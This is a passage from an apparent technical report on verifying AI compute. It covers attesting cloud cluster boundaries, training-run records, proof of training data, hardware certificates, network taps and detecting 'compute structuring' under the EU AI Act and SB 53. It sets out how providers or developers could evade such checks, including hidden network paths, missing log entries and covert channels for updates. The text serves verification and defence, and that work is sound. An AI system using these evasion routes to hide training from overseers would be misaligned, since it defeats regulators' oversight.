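| Scale-out cards run by a DPU | Provider only | As fast as the DPU applies new settings | No such rules among the measurements for ConnectX-8, the previous card |

Providers can also change many boundaries at once. NVIDIA advertises security profiles that set up isolation across tens of thousands of GPUs in minutes, and a provider could presumably change the boundaries of C's whole building as quickly.

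### Where isolation can fail

When several customers share one chip, they also share its caches, memory paths and power supply. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that this sharing can create security vulnerabilities and let one customer's work slow down another's. A fault in shared hardware can also corrupt another customer's results without producing an error. C avoids most of these problems because the developer rents whole GPUs.

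A more relevant weakness arises when customers rent different GPUs in the same server. The network supplier Juniper warns that separating these customers at the switch isn't enough, because the provider also has to isolate the GPUs inside the server. An attestation rule could avoid this problem by requiring each rented share to consist of whole servers.

Default settings can also defeat a partition's isolation. InfiniBand networks have a default partition, and NVIDIA's management software makes every server's network ports full members of it unless the provider changes the setting. Full members can communicate with every other member, so C's own partition would not isolate C from neighbors in the default one. NVIDIA recommends limited membership, which lets a port communicate only with full members such as the management nodes. A verifier has to check every partition that C's ports belong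 to, including the default.

A server can connect two partitions that have no port in common. Each InfiniBand port belongs to one customer partition, but a server can have several ports. A developer with two partitions could put seven of a server's ports in the first and one in the second, then use the server to pass updates between the partitions, while the partition tables would still show two separate groups.

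### Genuine software and live rules

Attestation can show that a switch is running the manufacturer's software but, as with the routers on the link to B, not which ports that software currently allows to communicate. An unmodified switch will enforce a rule that connects C to 900 outside GPUs just as reliably as a rule that keeps them apart.

The signed measurements for NVIDIA's network cards, DPUs and switches described here do not include partition keys, routing tables or rules for particular customers. For the ConnectX-8 network card, NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists hashes of the firmware, its stored configuration and the hardware configuration. The card also reports whether somebody has applied a debugging token since the last restart, which would give a verifier reason to be suspicious. The list for the BlueField-3 DPU covers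 firmware, security settings and counters that prevent a return to older versions (NVIDIA). NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches measure the start-up chain as far as the operating system kernel.

The firmware configuration on the ConnectX-8 list doesn't cover the rules. NVIDIA supplies reference values for it in advance, so its hash can't depend on which customers are using the card on a given day.

Yin and Wang describe the same gap from the customer's side. A customer on the B300 server can verify its protected virtual machine, the state of its GPUs, and the NVLink layout visible from inside its partition, but not the Fabric Manager program, that program's configuration, or the routing tables in the switches. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a virtual machine that can itself be attested, and signing the routing state.

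To prove which rules are in force, a device would have to extend its chain of start-up measurements to include the control program. That program would then sign its current table of rules together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier would need the whole table, since a hash alone doesn't show which ports can communicate. The verifier would also need evidence that the switches had applied the table, because the control program's record might be out of date.

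A regulator would also need reference values for the control program's host computer from someone other than the provider. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* describes the Infra Controller's method for servers as "trust on first use." The software treats a machine as sound when the provider first adds it, records its measurements, and compares later ones with that record. This can reveal tampering by a customer between rentals, but not a modification that the provider made before the first measurement.

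### A procedure for attesting the boundary

The procedure below treats C as a list of ports and checks what each port could reach. It is hypothetical, and current equipment can't complete the third step.

1. The provider lists every scale-up, scale-out and front-end port in C, and names the switch, DPU or control program that enforces the rules for each port.
2. Each of these devices signs its firmware measurements together with a fresh nonce, and the verifier compares them with the manufacturer's reference values.
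3. Each device signs its live rules. The verifier calculates from them which outside ports C can reach, including through storage, peering and servers that belong to two partitions.
4. The verifier sends test traffic from C to outside ports and confirms that it fails. It also sends traffic between ports inside C, which should succeed, to make sure that the test itself works.
5. The provider logs every change to the rules throughout the period of the claim.
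6. At the end, the verifier repeats the first four steps and checks that the log explains every difference.

The tests should use the same type of traffic as training, since a filter can block one type and allow another. They also need machines outside C to receive the traffic. The provider could lend its idle machines, but using machines rented to other customers would require those customers' permission.

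Random tests can easily miss a narrow opening. If $g$ of C's 990 GPUs can communicate with $h$ hidden GPUs among the 8,910 outside, and each GPU has one network connection, a random test finds an open path with probability

$$f = \frac{g\,h}{990 \times 8{,}910}$$

Suppose the provider secretly joins 100 outside GPUs to C. If every GPU in C can reach them, $f$ is 1.1 percent, and about 265 tests give a 95 percent chance of finding a path. If only one GPU in C can reach them, the verifier needs about 264,000 tests for the same chance. That one GPU could still send an uncompressed update for a trillion parameters in 10 seconds over its 1.6 Tbit/s connection. A verifier who has the live rules would find the path by reading the table once, so signed rules are much more valuable than tests.

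The log matters because the provider could open the path between tests and close it before the next one. A 10-second exchange could also fit between two of the Infra Controller's checks, which run every 60 seconds. Those checks are meant to correct mistakes and wouldn't stop a provider that controls the software.

Each log entry should record the time, the port, the old and new rules, and who requested the change. The log should also record the request separately from its result. In the Infra Controller, a provider can forcibly delete a customer's machine from the records, and by default the software doesn't wait for the machine's DPU to stop forwarding that customer's traffic. An entry for the deletion would therefore not prove that the connection had closed.

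To stop the provider from rewriting the log later, each entry could contain a hash of the previous one, and the provider could send the latest hash to the verifier every hour. Altering an earlier entry would then break the chain of hashes. The provider could still leave a change out of the log, so each enforcing device would also need a counter that increases whenever its rules change. If a switch signs a count of 41 changes and the log contains 40, the verifier knows that one is missing.

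### What GPU confidential computing adds

In a shared cloud, confidential computing shields a customer from both the provider and other customers. Alibaba Cloud says that in its version, the provider's own software can reset a GPU but can't read the data on it. Data is encrypted as it travels between the main processor and the GPU, and a firewall blocks other GPUs from reading the GPU's memory directly over NVLink. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin also encrypts the NVLink traffic across a rack. The technology is spreading through shared clouds, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 companies adopting it, including CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure.

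The main benefit for a verifier is that each GPU in C can sign a report about its own identity and state. This makes it hard for the provider to substitute other chips or claim that C contains GPUs that don't exist. The protected virtual machine can also run an agreed program that checks the layout visible from inside the share.

But this protection is against outsiders, so it doesn't stop the developer from deliberately sending its updates to a hidden pool to train with it. Confidential computing may even make the verifier's job harder, because a provider that can't see the customer's data has fewer ways to notice an undeclared training run. The provider can still measure the amount and timing of network traffic.

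Some operations also run more slowly. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8 percent of its normal speed, but transfers between the main processor and the GPU fell to about a fifth of theirs. Text generation slowed by 13 to 27 percent, although changing one scheduling setting recovered more than half of the loss in one test. Most of these figures come from single runs. Yin and Wang measured inference, not training, and left scale-out networks to later work. Most of C's boundary lies on the scale-out network, so their results provide little evidence about whether a customer could attest a share of this size.

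### Evidence about the provider

Every step of the procedure depends on the provider, which runs the control programs, keeps the log and supplies the machines for the tests, so it can join C to another share and leave the change out of its records. An independent provider may have little reason to risk doing this for one customer. A provider that trains its own models in the same building has a much stronger reason, because it is both the developer and the party that sets the boundary.

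A verifier can make false records harder to maintain by asking the provider to attest the whole fabric and divide it into shares. Every port would appear once, either under a customer or as idle. In the example, the entries would have to add up to 40,000 H100-equivalents: 4,000 for C, 30,000 for other customers and 6,000 idle. To hide 1,000 H100-equivalents that it had joined to C, the provider would have to misstate another entry as well as C's. The other customers could check their own entries without seeing anyone else's, and an inspector could check whether the racks listed as idle were drawing full power.

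Business records provide a further check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that providers already record chip-hours, the network layout of GPUs and their bandwidth use, and it rates monitoring based on such records as deployable now. If C's bill covers 990 GPUs but its traffic records show regular exchanges with 1,200, the provider should have to explain the difference. These records cover only one provider's business, so they would miss chips that the developer rents elsewhere.

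Restricting what the provider can do would give the verifier stronger evidence. The subnet manager, Fabric Manager and DPU software could run in protected environments that accept only logged changes, and the verifier could attest the programs that enforce this. The provider would then have to compromise one of those programs or lay an undeclared cable to join two shares secretly. Until such systems exist, the verifier can treat C's 4,000 H100-equivalents as a claim that depends on the provider's honesty, and the fabric's 40,000 as the upper limit on what the developer could have used in that building.

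## Attesting the training run instead of the machines

A cloud provider can move the boundary of share C in seconds, and the boundaries around A1, A2 and B depend on which links a rule counts. A regulator who wants to know how a developer made a particular model could avoid some of these difficulties by using the training run as the attestation unit. The developer would then account for every change to the model, wherever the work took place. Site B would be part of the unit if it helped to change the model, regardless of the speed of its connection to A1.

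### What a run record contains

A run record is a signed account of how one model was produced. The record in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes a commitment to the dataset, hashes of the run's manifest and its starting and final states, a public random seed, and proofs for each pass through the data. A commitment is a hash that a developer hands over before revealing the data, which makes any later change to the data detectable.

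These fields describe the computation but not the machines. A run across several sites also needs a list of the chips that took part and a count of their operations. Suppose the developer trains the trillion-parameter model on A1 and B for 100 days in steps of 30 seconds, and adds an entry to the record every hour:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Hash of the weights before the first step, and the seed that generated them | Shows that the run did not begin from an undeclared model |
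| Code | Hash of the training program and its settings | Lets a verifier repeat part of the run |
| Data | Commitment to the data, in order of use | Prevents the developer from changing the data list later |
| Chips | Signed list of the GPUs at each site during the hour | Shows when a site joined or left |
| Operations | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ | Allows a comparison with the chips' capacity |
| Weights | Hash of the model at the end of the hour | Connects each entry to the next |

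The record is tiny, but the developer must also keep the weights behind each hash in case the verifier asks for them. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy takes 2 terabytes and all 2,400 copies take 4.8 petabytes. The drives would cost about 86,000 euros at the price Cankaya and colleagues use, 500 euros for a 28-terabyte drive. Saving the optimizer's internal values too could multiply that cost several times, but it would still be small for a run of this size.

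The operations field can expose a missing site. If the developer lists only A1's chips, those chips would have to run at about 80 percent of their peak speed to do all the declared work, instead of the 40 percent assumed so far. That is suspicious but possible, because *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the utilization of AI chips at from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. If A2 had also contributed, A1's chips would have to run at 120 percent of their peak speed, which is impossible, so the record would be false.

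### Tying together the records of separate sites

Each site can keep its own record, and a verifier can look for points where the records agree. If A1 and B exchange gradients at every step and apply the same update with the same arithmetic, their copies of the model are identical after each step, so the hashes should match. The sites may divide the model among their chips differently, so they should hash fixed blocks of parameters and then hash the list of those hashes. The final hash doesn't depend on which chip holds which block.

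With DiLoCo and an exchange every 100 steps, the copies agree only right after an exchange. Entries from A1 and B at step 120 won't match, even if both sites are honest. So the sites need to write an entry at each of the run's 2,880 exchanges.

Streaming methods send parts of the model at different times, so the complete copies may never match, but the sites can still compare one fragment at a time. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer could give every new fragment a version number and a hash, and each pool could record when it installed that version. Gossip methods don't require any two copies to become identical, so the sites can compare only the messages. If A1 records the hash of an update it sent and B records the same hash for an update it received, the verifier can connect the two records. Matching message hashes works for every method, even when the sites exchange updates through a storage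 service.

Matching hashes show that two sites held the same weights, but not that both trained them, because B might have downloaded a copy to serve users. Different hashes are even weaker evidence of separate runs, because a developer could change one parameter in a trillion and get a completely different hash. Hash matching helps an honest developer show that two sites took part in one run. To catch a developer who denies it, the verifier has to recompute some of the training and check whether the declared data and chips could have produced the result.

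### Why recomputed weights may not match

Even an honest developer's weights may not match when a verifier recomputes them. Computers round the result of almost every operation, so the order of a sum can change its answer. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In symbols, with $\oplus$ for addition with rounding,

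$$(a \oplus b) \oplus c \neq a \oplus (b \oplus c) \quad \text{in general.}$$

GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different models of GPU group them differently. According to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), chips also differ in how they round a multiplication followed by an addition, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and how they generate random numbers. A software setting that makes one machine's results repeatable doesn't make them match the results from another type of machine. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that small differences can accumulate over a whole run and change the final weights and the model's behavior.

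A verifier can allow for this by accepting a close result. Suppose the developer reports weights $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ at the start and end of a segment, and the verifier's own calculation ends at $\hat{W}_i$. The segment passes if the error is small compared with the distance the weights moved:

$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)} < \epsilon$$

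A larger $\epsilon$ causes fewer false alarms but gives a dishonest developer more room to alter the weights.

The alternative is to remove the differences. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using operations that give identical bits on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Their software always adds numbers in the same order and arranges the training data in one fixed sequence of numbered windows, each 4,097 tokens long. With $R$ workers, worker $r$ takes every window whose number leaves remainder $r$ when divided by $R$. Adding workers changes who reads a window but not when the run uses it. Anyone can therefore repeat a single step on one device and compare the result bit for bit. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues invite many people to check different steps.

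This comes close to a record of the run that is independent of the machines, so the weight hashes would be the same whether the developer used A1 alone or A1 and B together. The list of chips would need separate signed evidence.

Fixing the order of operations also slows computation. *Hawkeye* describes the slowdowns as often significant, and *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimized training. A frontier developer would probably prefer approximate matching unless a rule required exact replay.

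### Snapshots on the chips

An early proposal combined run records with inspections of individual chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described it as follows:

1. At random times, firmware on each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory to the developer's storage. The firmware keeps a hash of the copy on the chip or sends it, signed, to a trusted server.
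2. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of the chips. They check serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For every hash they find, the developer must supply a transcript that leads to those weights. Trusted computers repeat parts of the training to check it.

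Large runs are easy to catch this way because they use so many chips. If a share $\phi$ of the developer's chips took part, and each saves $f$ snapshots a day on average for $T$ days, the chance that a sampled chip holds evidence is $q = \phi(1-e^{-fT})$. To find at least one such chip with probability $p$, the inspectors need

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

A1 and B make up 65 percent of the developer's capacity. With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day window, three inspections give a 90 percent chance. Smaller runs require far more inspections. Shavit calculated that an owner of 100,000 chips would need 60 inspections a year for runs of about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, but 24,300 for runs the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Both figures apply to runs that eventually reach at least twice the size the rule allows.

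Shavit presented this as a design with open problems. The firmware has to find where a program keeps its weights. It also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modeling, so some chips would need exemptions. The hardest problem is preventing the developer from inventing a second, innocent-looking transcript that ends in the same weights.

### Proof of training data

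Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked on this problem of false transcripts. They derived the run's random seed from the data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins values end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one example on the list, the order changes completely and no longer fits the saved weights.

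They also found a way to test, with little compute, whether training used the declared data. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier can therefore check whether each saved copy of the model does unusually well on the data that the developer claims to have just used. Sudden jumps in the weights are another warning sign. If a segment of training looks suspicious, the verifier reruns it.

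Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Testing 1 percent of the data takes about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any repeated training. The tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs and transcripts that placed invented weights between two real copies. They also distinguished an honest segment from one in which training had skipped 5 percent of the declared data.

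Undeclared extra data was harder to find. When the researchers added 50 percent more data of the same kind to one segment, or 5 percent of a different kind, the memorization test did not detect the addition. The jump in the weights revealed it, and repeating the segment confirmed it. The researchers concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, as well as small changes that insert a hidden behavior.

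If the developer hides B's contribution to a run at A1, that contribution is also undeclared data. It would double the data in every segment. This addition is twice the largest one tested in the experiments, so repeating a few random segments should expose it.

The developer could try to avoid this by disguising B's updates as training data. Baker and colleagues warn that a training program could copy precomputed weights out of its supposed data instead of learning from it. The program could copy B's gradients in the same way, and a verifier who ran it would get the expected result. So the verifier also has to check that the code performs gradient descent. Baker and colleagues suggest running the program's parts separately, so that the function that updates the weights can't read the training data.

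### Signing each update during the run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead describes a system that produces the evidence as the model trains. A program running beside the trainer writes one signed entry per update. Each entry contains a hash of the data and short summaries of the weights and the optimizer's values before and after the update. The entries form a hash chain, like the log of rule changes for share C.

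To summarize the weights quickly, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes the result. A dishonest change must either alter this summary or affect many weights at once. The system also checks a random selection of updates by repeating them. Suppose it repeats one update in a thousand, and 1 percent of the 288,000 steps in the A1–B run are false. The formula used for random snapshots of a link gives a 94 percent chance of finding at least one false step, leaving aside any attempt to forge the summaries. If only ten steps are false, the chance falls to 1 percent. This weakness matters less to a regulator of large-scale compute than to one looking for a hidden backdoor.

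Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, including runs across several host computers. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. Cryptographic proofs of the whole calculation would require less trust in the machines, but they cite a time of just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

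The practical version depends on a disguised program running on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't copy or alter it. That is a strong assumption when the developer is a company or government with full control of the hardware, and a verifier would probably want protected hardware instead.

### Certificates from the hardware

Workload certificates would provide this protection at the level of the chips. Baker and colleagues outline a system in which the chips can run only approved system software, which signs a statement about each job:

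1. The developer declares whether the job is training or inference, and which parts of memory hold the weights and data.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the movement of data. In training, for example, the chips should regularly combine values for all the weights.
3. The software tests whether the model and data follow the rules, or signs a log so that somebody can test them later.
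4. The chips store a count of their certificates, so that the developer can't discard one unnoticed.

The processor in charge of a cluster could also record every chip's identity in the certificate, providing the list of participants that a purely numerical record lacks. For the A1–B run, the two sites could issue separate certificates and link them through the hashes of their updates.

Baker and colleagues describe a design but give no error rates. A limited version exists as open-source software, but checking the declarations is difficult because a developer can disguise weights as ordinary data. Baker and colleagues also doubt that current chips are secure enough, citing an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features.

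### Fingerprints of the traffic

Network taps could supply evidence without relying on the AI chips. Baker and colleagues considered placing them between servers to record a sample of the traffic during training. But traffic inside a cluster is so fast that one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

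The design that Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026 places the taps at the outer edge of a data center instead. Data passes through it in four stages:

1. A device intercepts the traffic between the data center and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a secret message, using random numbers to which both sides contribute.
2. It releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
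3. A processor hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything that leaves on this line.
4. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes. The developer sends the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that the hashes match.

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. For 100,000 GPUs that serve users, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the developer would have to store 1,260 petabytes of data a year, at a cost of about 22.5 million euros. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and the cost is still less than 1 percent of the data center's. These figures are all calculations, since nobody has built the device.

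The design is for inference, but gradients travelling between A1 and B would cross the same boundary. If taps at both sites grouped the packets identically, a hash of data leaving A1 should reappear at B. Storing the 576 petabytes of uncompressed gradients from the 100-day run would take about 10 million euros' worth of drives. If the sites instead exchanged compressed gradients every 100 steps, three drives would be enough.

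Some information could still leak out because repeated inference doesn't give exactly the same output, which leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 40 Mbit/s for 200,000 GPUs working at full speed. If half of those GPUs served users and the others trained a model, the leak would be 20 Mbit/s, enough to send a compressed trillion-parameter update about every 365 steps. A hidden partner outside could therefore take part in the training. More repeatable inference would reduce this leak. The design doesn't limit hidden messages sent into the data center.

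### Where a run begins and ends

A developer could disguise one large run as many small ones, each starting from the weights the last one ended with. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights generated from a short seed. This works for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Later stages start from a trained model, so their records have to identify the parent model by its hash. The verifier can then follow the records back to a random start. How much of the training in this chain counts toward a legal limit has to be decided separately.

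Reinforcement learning is harder to record because the model generates its own training data. The developer can't commit to that data in advance, so the proof-of-training-data method doesn't apply. The developer could instead commit to the questions and the program that scores the answers. After each round, the developer would add to the record a hash of the answers and the version of the model that wrote them. A verifier could then regenerate some of the answers. If the rule counts generating answers as part of the run, the list of chips should include the pools that generated them.

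In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model can start from random weights and pass Shavit's test, although much of what it learns comes from the older model. Its record therefore needs to track links to earlier models through the data as well as the weights. For synthetic data, Baker and colleagues suggest asking the developer for the program that produced it. That is less useful if the outputs came from another company's model, because the developer may not have access to that model's weights.

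Suppose A1 and B train separate copies of the same starting model for 100 days and then merge them by averaging the weights. The averaging takes about two trillion operations, a tiny fraction of the computation in a single training step. The developer could call this two runs and a merge, or one run with a single exchange at the end. DiLoCo performs much the same operation every 100 steps, so there is no natural number of exchanges at which two runs become one. A rule could avoid the question by putting every model that contributed to the final weights in the same unit.

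### Showing that no other run exists

A perfect record of the A1–B run doesn't show whether A2 trained a second model at the same time. To rule that out, the verifier has to account for every chip's time. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the chip-hours in the certificates with the total the developer's hardware could have provided. Power meters and other sensors could provide a separate estimate.

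Small gaps in this account can hide large runs. If 5 percent of A1's capacity goes unrecorded for 100 days, those chips could perform about $10^{25}$ operations at 40 percent of their peak speed. MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training runs a tenth of that size. The developer could also hide work by exaggerating what the declared run needed, for instance by adding useless calculations to the code or claiming to have repeated a job.

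The account also covers only the chips on the verifier's list. If the list omits share C, that share's 4,000 H100-equivalents could perform $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations in the same 100 days. Shavit proposes a directory to track every AI chip from the factory to its owner, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023. But many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

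The verifier therefore still has to determine which machines are covered, but the task is simpler. The verifier needs a complete list of chips and an account of what each one did. It no longer needs a threshold for the links between them, although an unexplained link would still be a good reason to examine two records more closely.

### Trade secrets and maturity

Checking a run record is more intrusive than checking a list of hardware because it requires examining the weights, code and data. Shavit suggests doing this on a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connection. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of these files, then loads the files themselves into the cluster, and only the result of the check comes out. Both sides would have to trust the cluster's machines, which would need to be similar enough to the developer's own to repeat parts of the training.

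| Unit and method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines: full graph | Which listed chips connect to one another | The layout of each site, but no models or data | Products attest up to a rack; joining sites is untested |
| Machines: signed total and border ports | Amount of hardware and outside links, if the site's count is honest | Size and outside capacity | Untested |
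| Run: chip snapshots | That sampled chips worked on declared runs | Hashes, with full records inside a trusted cluster | Proposal with open problems |
| Run: proof of training data | That most of the declared data produced the model | Data, weights and code, to the verifier | Experiments on models of up to 1 billion parameters |
| Run: exact public replay | That every checked step follows from the record | Everything, to everyone | One finished model with 1.6 billion parameters |
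| Run: signed updates | That most updates followed the declared program | Answers about the data used; the training method can stay private | Experiments on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
| Run: workload certificates | What the chips ran and, with a full account of their time, that they ran nothing else | Possibly only the results of tests | Limited open-source version |
| Run: traffic fingerprints | That traffic through the taps fits the declared work | Hashes, with the original data inside a secure facility | Design only |

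## Adding up compute that is split across sites and owners

A run record covers the work on one model, wherever that work took place. A law that applies above a training compute threshold also needs an aggregation rule, which specifies when separate holdings or workloads count as one. Without such a rule, a developer could report the run on A1 and B as two jobs, each half the size, either to escape the law or because it honestly regards them as separate.

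### Totals per model in the EU and California

The European Union's AI Act adds up compute by model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's recitals count every activity meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also count cumulative compute for each model.

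California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

Both laws therefore use a sum of roughly this form:

$$C_m = \sum_{s}\ \sum_{j \in J_{s,m}} o_j$$

where $J_{s,m}$ is the set of jobs at site $s$ that contributed to model $m$, and $o_j$ is the number of operations in job $j$. Nothing in the sum depends on the distance between sites, the speed of a link or the owner of a building. The 100-day run on A1 and B comes to $4.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and it would come to the same number if the developer trained in A1 alone for 200 days. Executive Order 14110's default test for foreign cloud customers, by contrast, depended on location as well.

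A total per model still has to come from somewhere. Erben and colleagues discuss two ways to estimate it, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters:

$$C = n\,p\,u\,T \qquad \text{or} \qquad C = 6\,N\,D$$

In the first formula, $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ their peak speed, $u$ the share of that speed they reach and $T$ the length of the run in seconds. In the second, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For the run on A1 and B, both give $4.1 \times 10^{26}$. Leaving out B's chips would create a visible mismatch, as it would in a run record. A developer could make the two estimates agree again by also understating the number of tokens, so the comparison detects careless reports more reliably than dishonest ones.

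Regulators currently depend mostly on developers to report their compute honestly. The essay *flop around and find out llm training workload size* notes that the thresholds in both laws rest entirely on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check a reported total or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

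### Compute structuring

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) defines compute structuring as splitting or modifying AI workloads to avoid regulation. The name comes from finance, where people break up a large cash payment so that no part triggers a report.

Structuring differs from ordinary multi-site training in its purpose. A developer that splits a run between A1 and B because neither building has enough power, and reports the whole run, is not structuring. It would be structuring if it declared the run as two small jobs to stay below a threshold. The hardware would be the same in both cases, so the evidence has to come from the declarations, the run records and the people involved.

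According to Seferis and Fist, a developer can run the parts of one training job one after another, run them in parallel under different accounts or providers, or disguise the work as something other than training. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training makes it easier to run the parts in parallel.

Structuring can also involve hardware that the developer owns. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that developers could train at frontier scale on scattered hardware that escapes registration. MIRI's added memory limit is meant to reduce this risk.

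### A proposal for detecting it in the cloud

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers could detect structuring with information that they mostly have already. Their argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Providers record the hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use of each workload without reading the customer's code or data.
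- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers share reports on large workloads with one another or with a central regulator, using identifiers instead of names if necessary.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, since a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

The last assumption sets a realistic goal, which is to make evasion take at least three years rather than to make secret training impossible. By then, the leading models will have advanced.

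One of the proposal's two algorithms classifies individual workloads. If a customer declares a workload as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise the provider compares the workload's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers with a threshold for each. A workload that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, one that exceeds only some counts as potential training, and one that exceeds none counts as something else.

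The other algorithm looks for workloads that might belong together:

1. It collects all of a customer's workloads that the sorting step marked as training or potential training.
2. It adds up those that ran one after another and calculates their combined speed.
3. It adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. It repeats the calculation for combinations of sequential and parallel workloads.
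5. It marks the customer for inspection if any total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three to four years.

The speed test sets a very low threshold for inspection. To perform $10^{26}$ operations in three years, a customer needs to average about $1.06 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, which is the peak speed of roughly 1,070 H100s or fewer than four Vera Rubin racks. Share C has almost four times that capacity, so its provider would mark the developer for inspection even if C were used only to answer users' questions.

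Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be capable of frontier training and consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) also recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. But flagging every customer with four racks will create a lot of work for inspectors, and more each year as chips improve. A regulator would probably have to raise the speed threshold or use other evidence to decide whom to inspect first.

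The limit on data exchange is harder to set. Seferis and Fist suggest multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For a trillion-parameter model with 288,000 updates, the product is 576 petabytes. Dividing it by a thousand gives a limit of 576 terabytes, and dividing it by ten thousand gives 58 terabytes. A1 and B exchange about 79 terabytes of compressed data over 100 days, so the algorithm would connect them only under the lower limit. A2's ordinary backups, at 5 gigabits per second, would total 5,400 terabytes over the same period, which exceeds both limits.

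Seferis and Fist say their method fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently, because there is then too little traffic to connect them. The problem gets worse if each part can also be small. They considered this unlikely at frontier scale because the experiments they cite used only four servers with eight chips each. Google has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions, which weakens their argument but doesn't settle the question. Seferis and Fist suggest that attestation by the hardware itself may become necessary if such training methods improve.

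The proposal has other gaps. It applies to one customer at a time, so somebody has to recognize when two customers are really one. It also relies on cloud providers to report, but the developer in the four-pool example owns A1, A2 and B, so no provider would report on 180,000 of its 184,000 H100-equivalents.

A 2025 RAND study is less optimistic. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, RAND used a game-theoretic model to show that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, could in theory be hidden as 58 separate workloads of $10^{22}$ each. BLOOM's whole run was less than a hundredth of the $10^{26}$ operations that Seferis and Fist use as their example, so this result doesn't refute them. But it does show that their second algorithm depends on their first, because the second adds up only the workloads that the first has marked. For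 this reason, Seferis and Fist set the first algorithm's screen for total operations at $10^{24}$, a hundredth of the legal threshold.

### Knowing who the customer is

To add up workloads by customer, providers need to identify the customer behind each account. Banks call this "know your customer", and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed a similar scheme for the cloud. The scheme's threshold would be a total number of operations, which providers can estimate from the chip-hours they bill.

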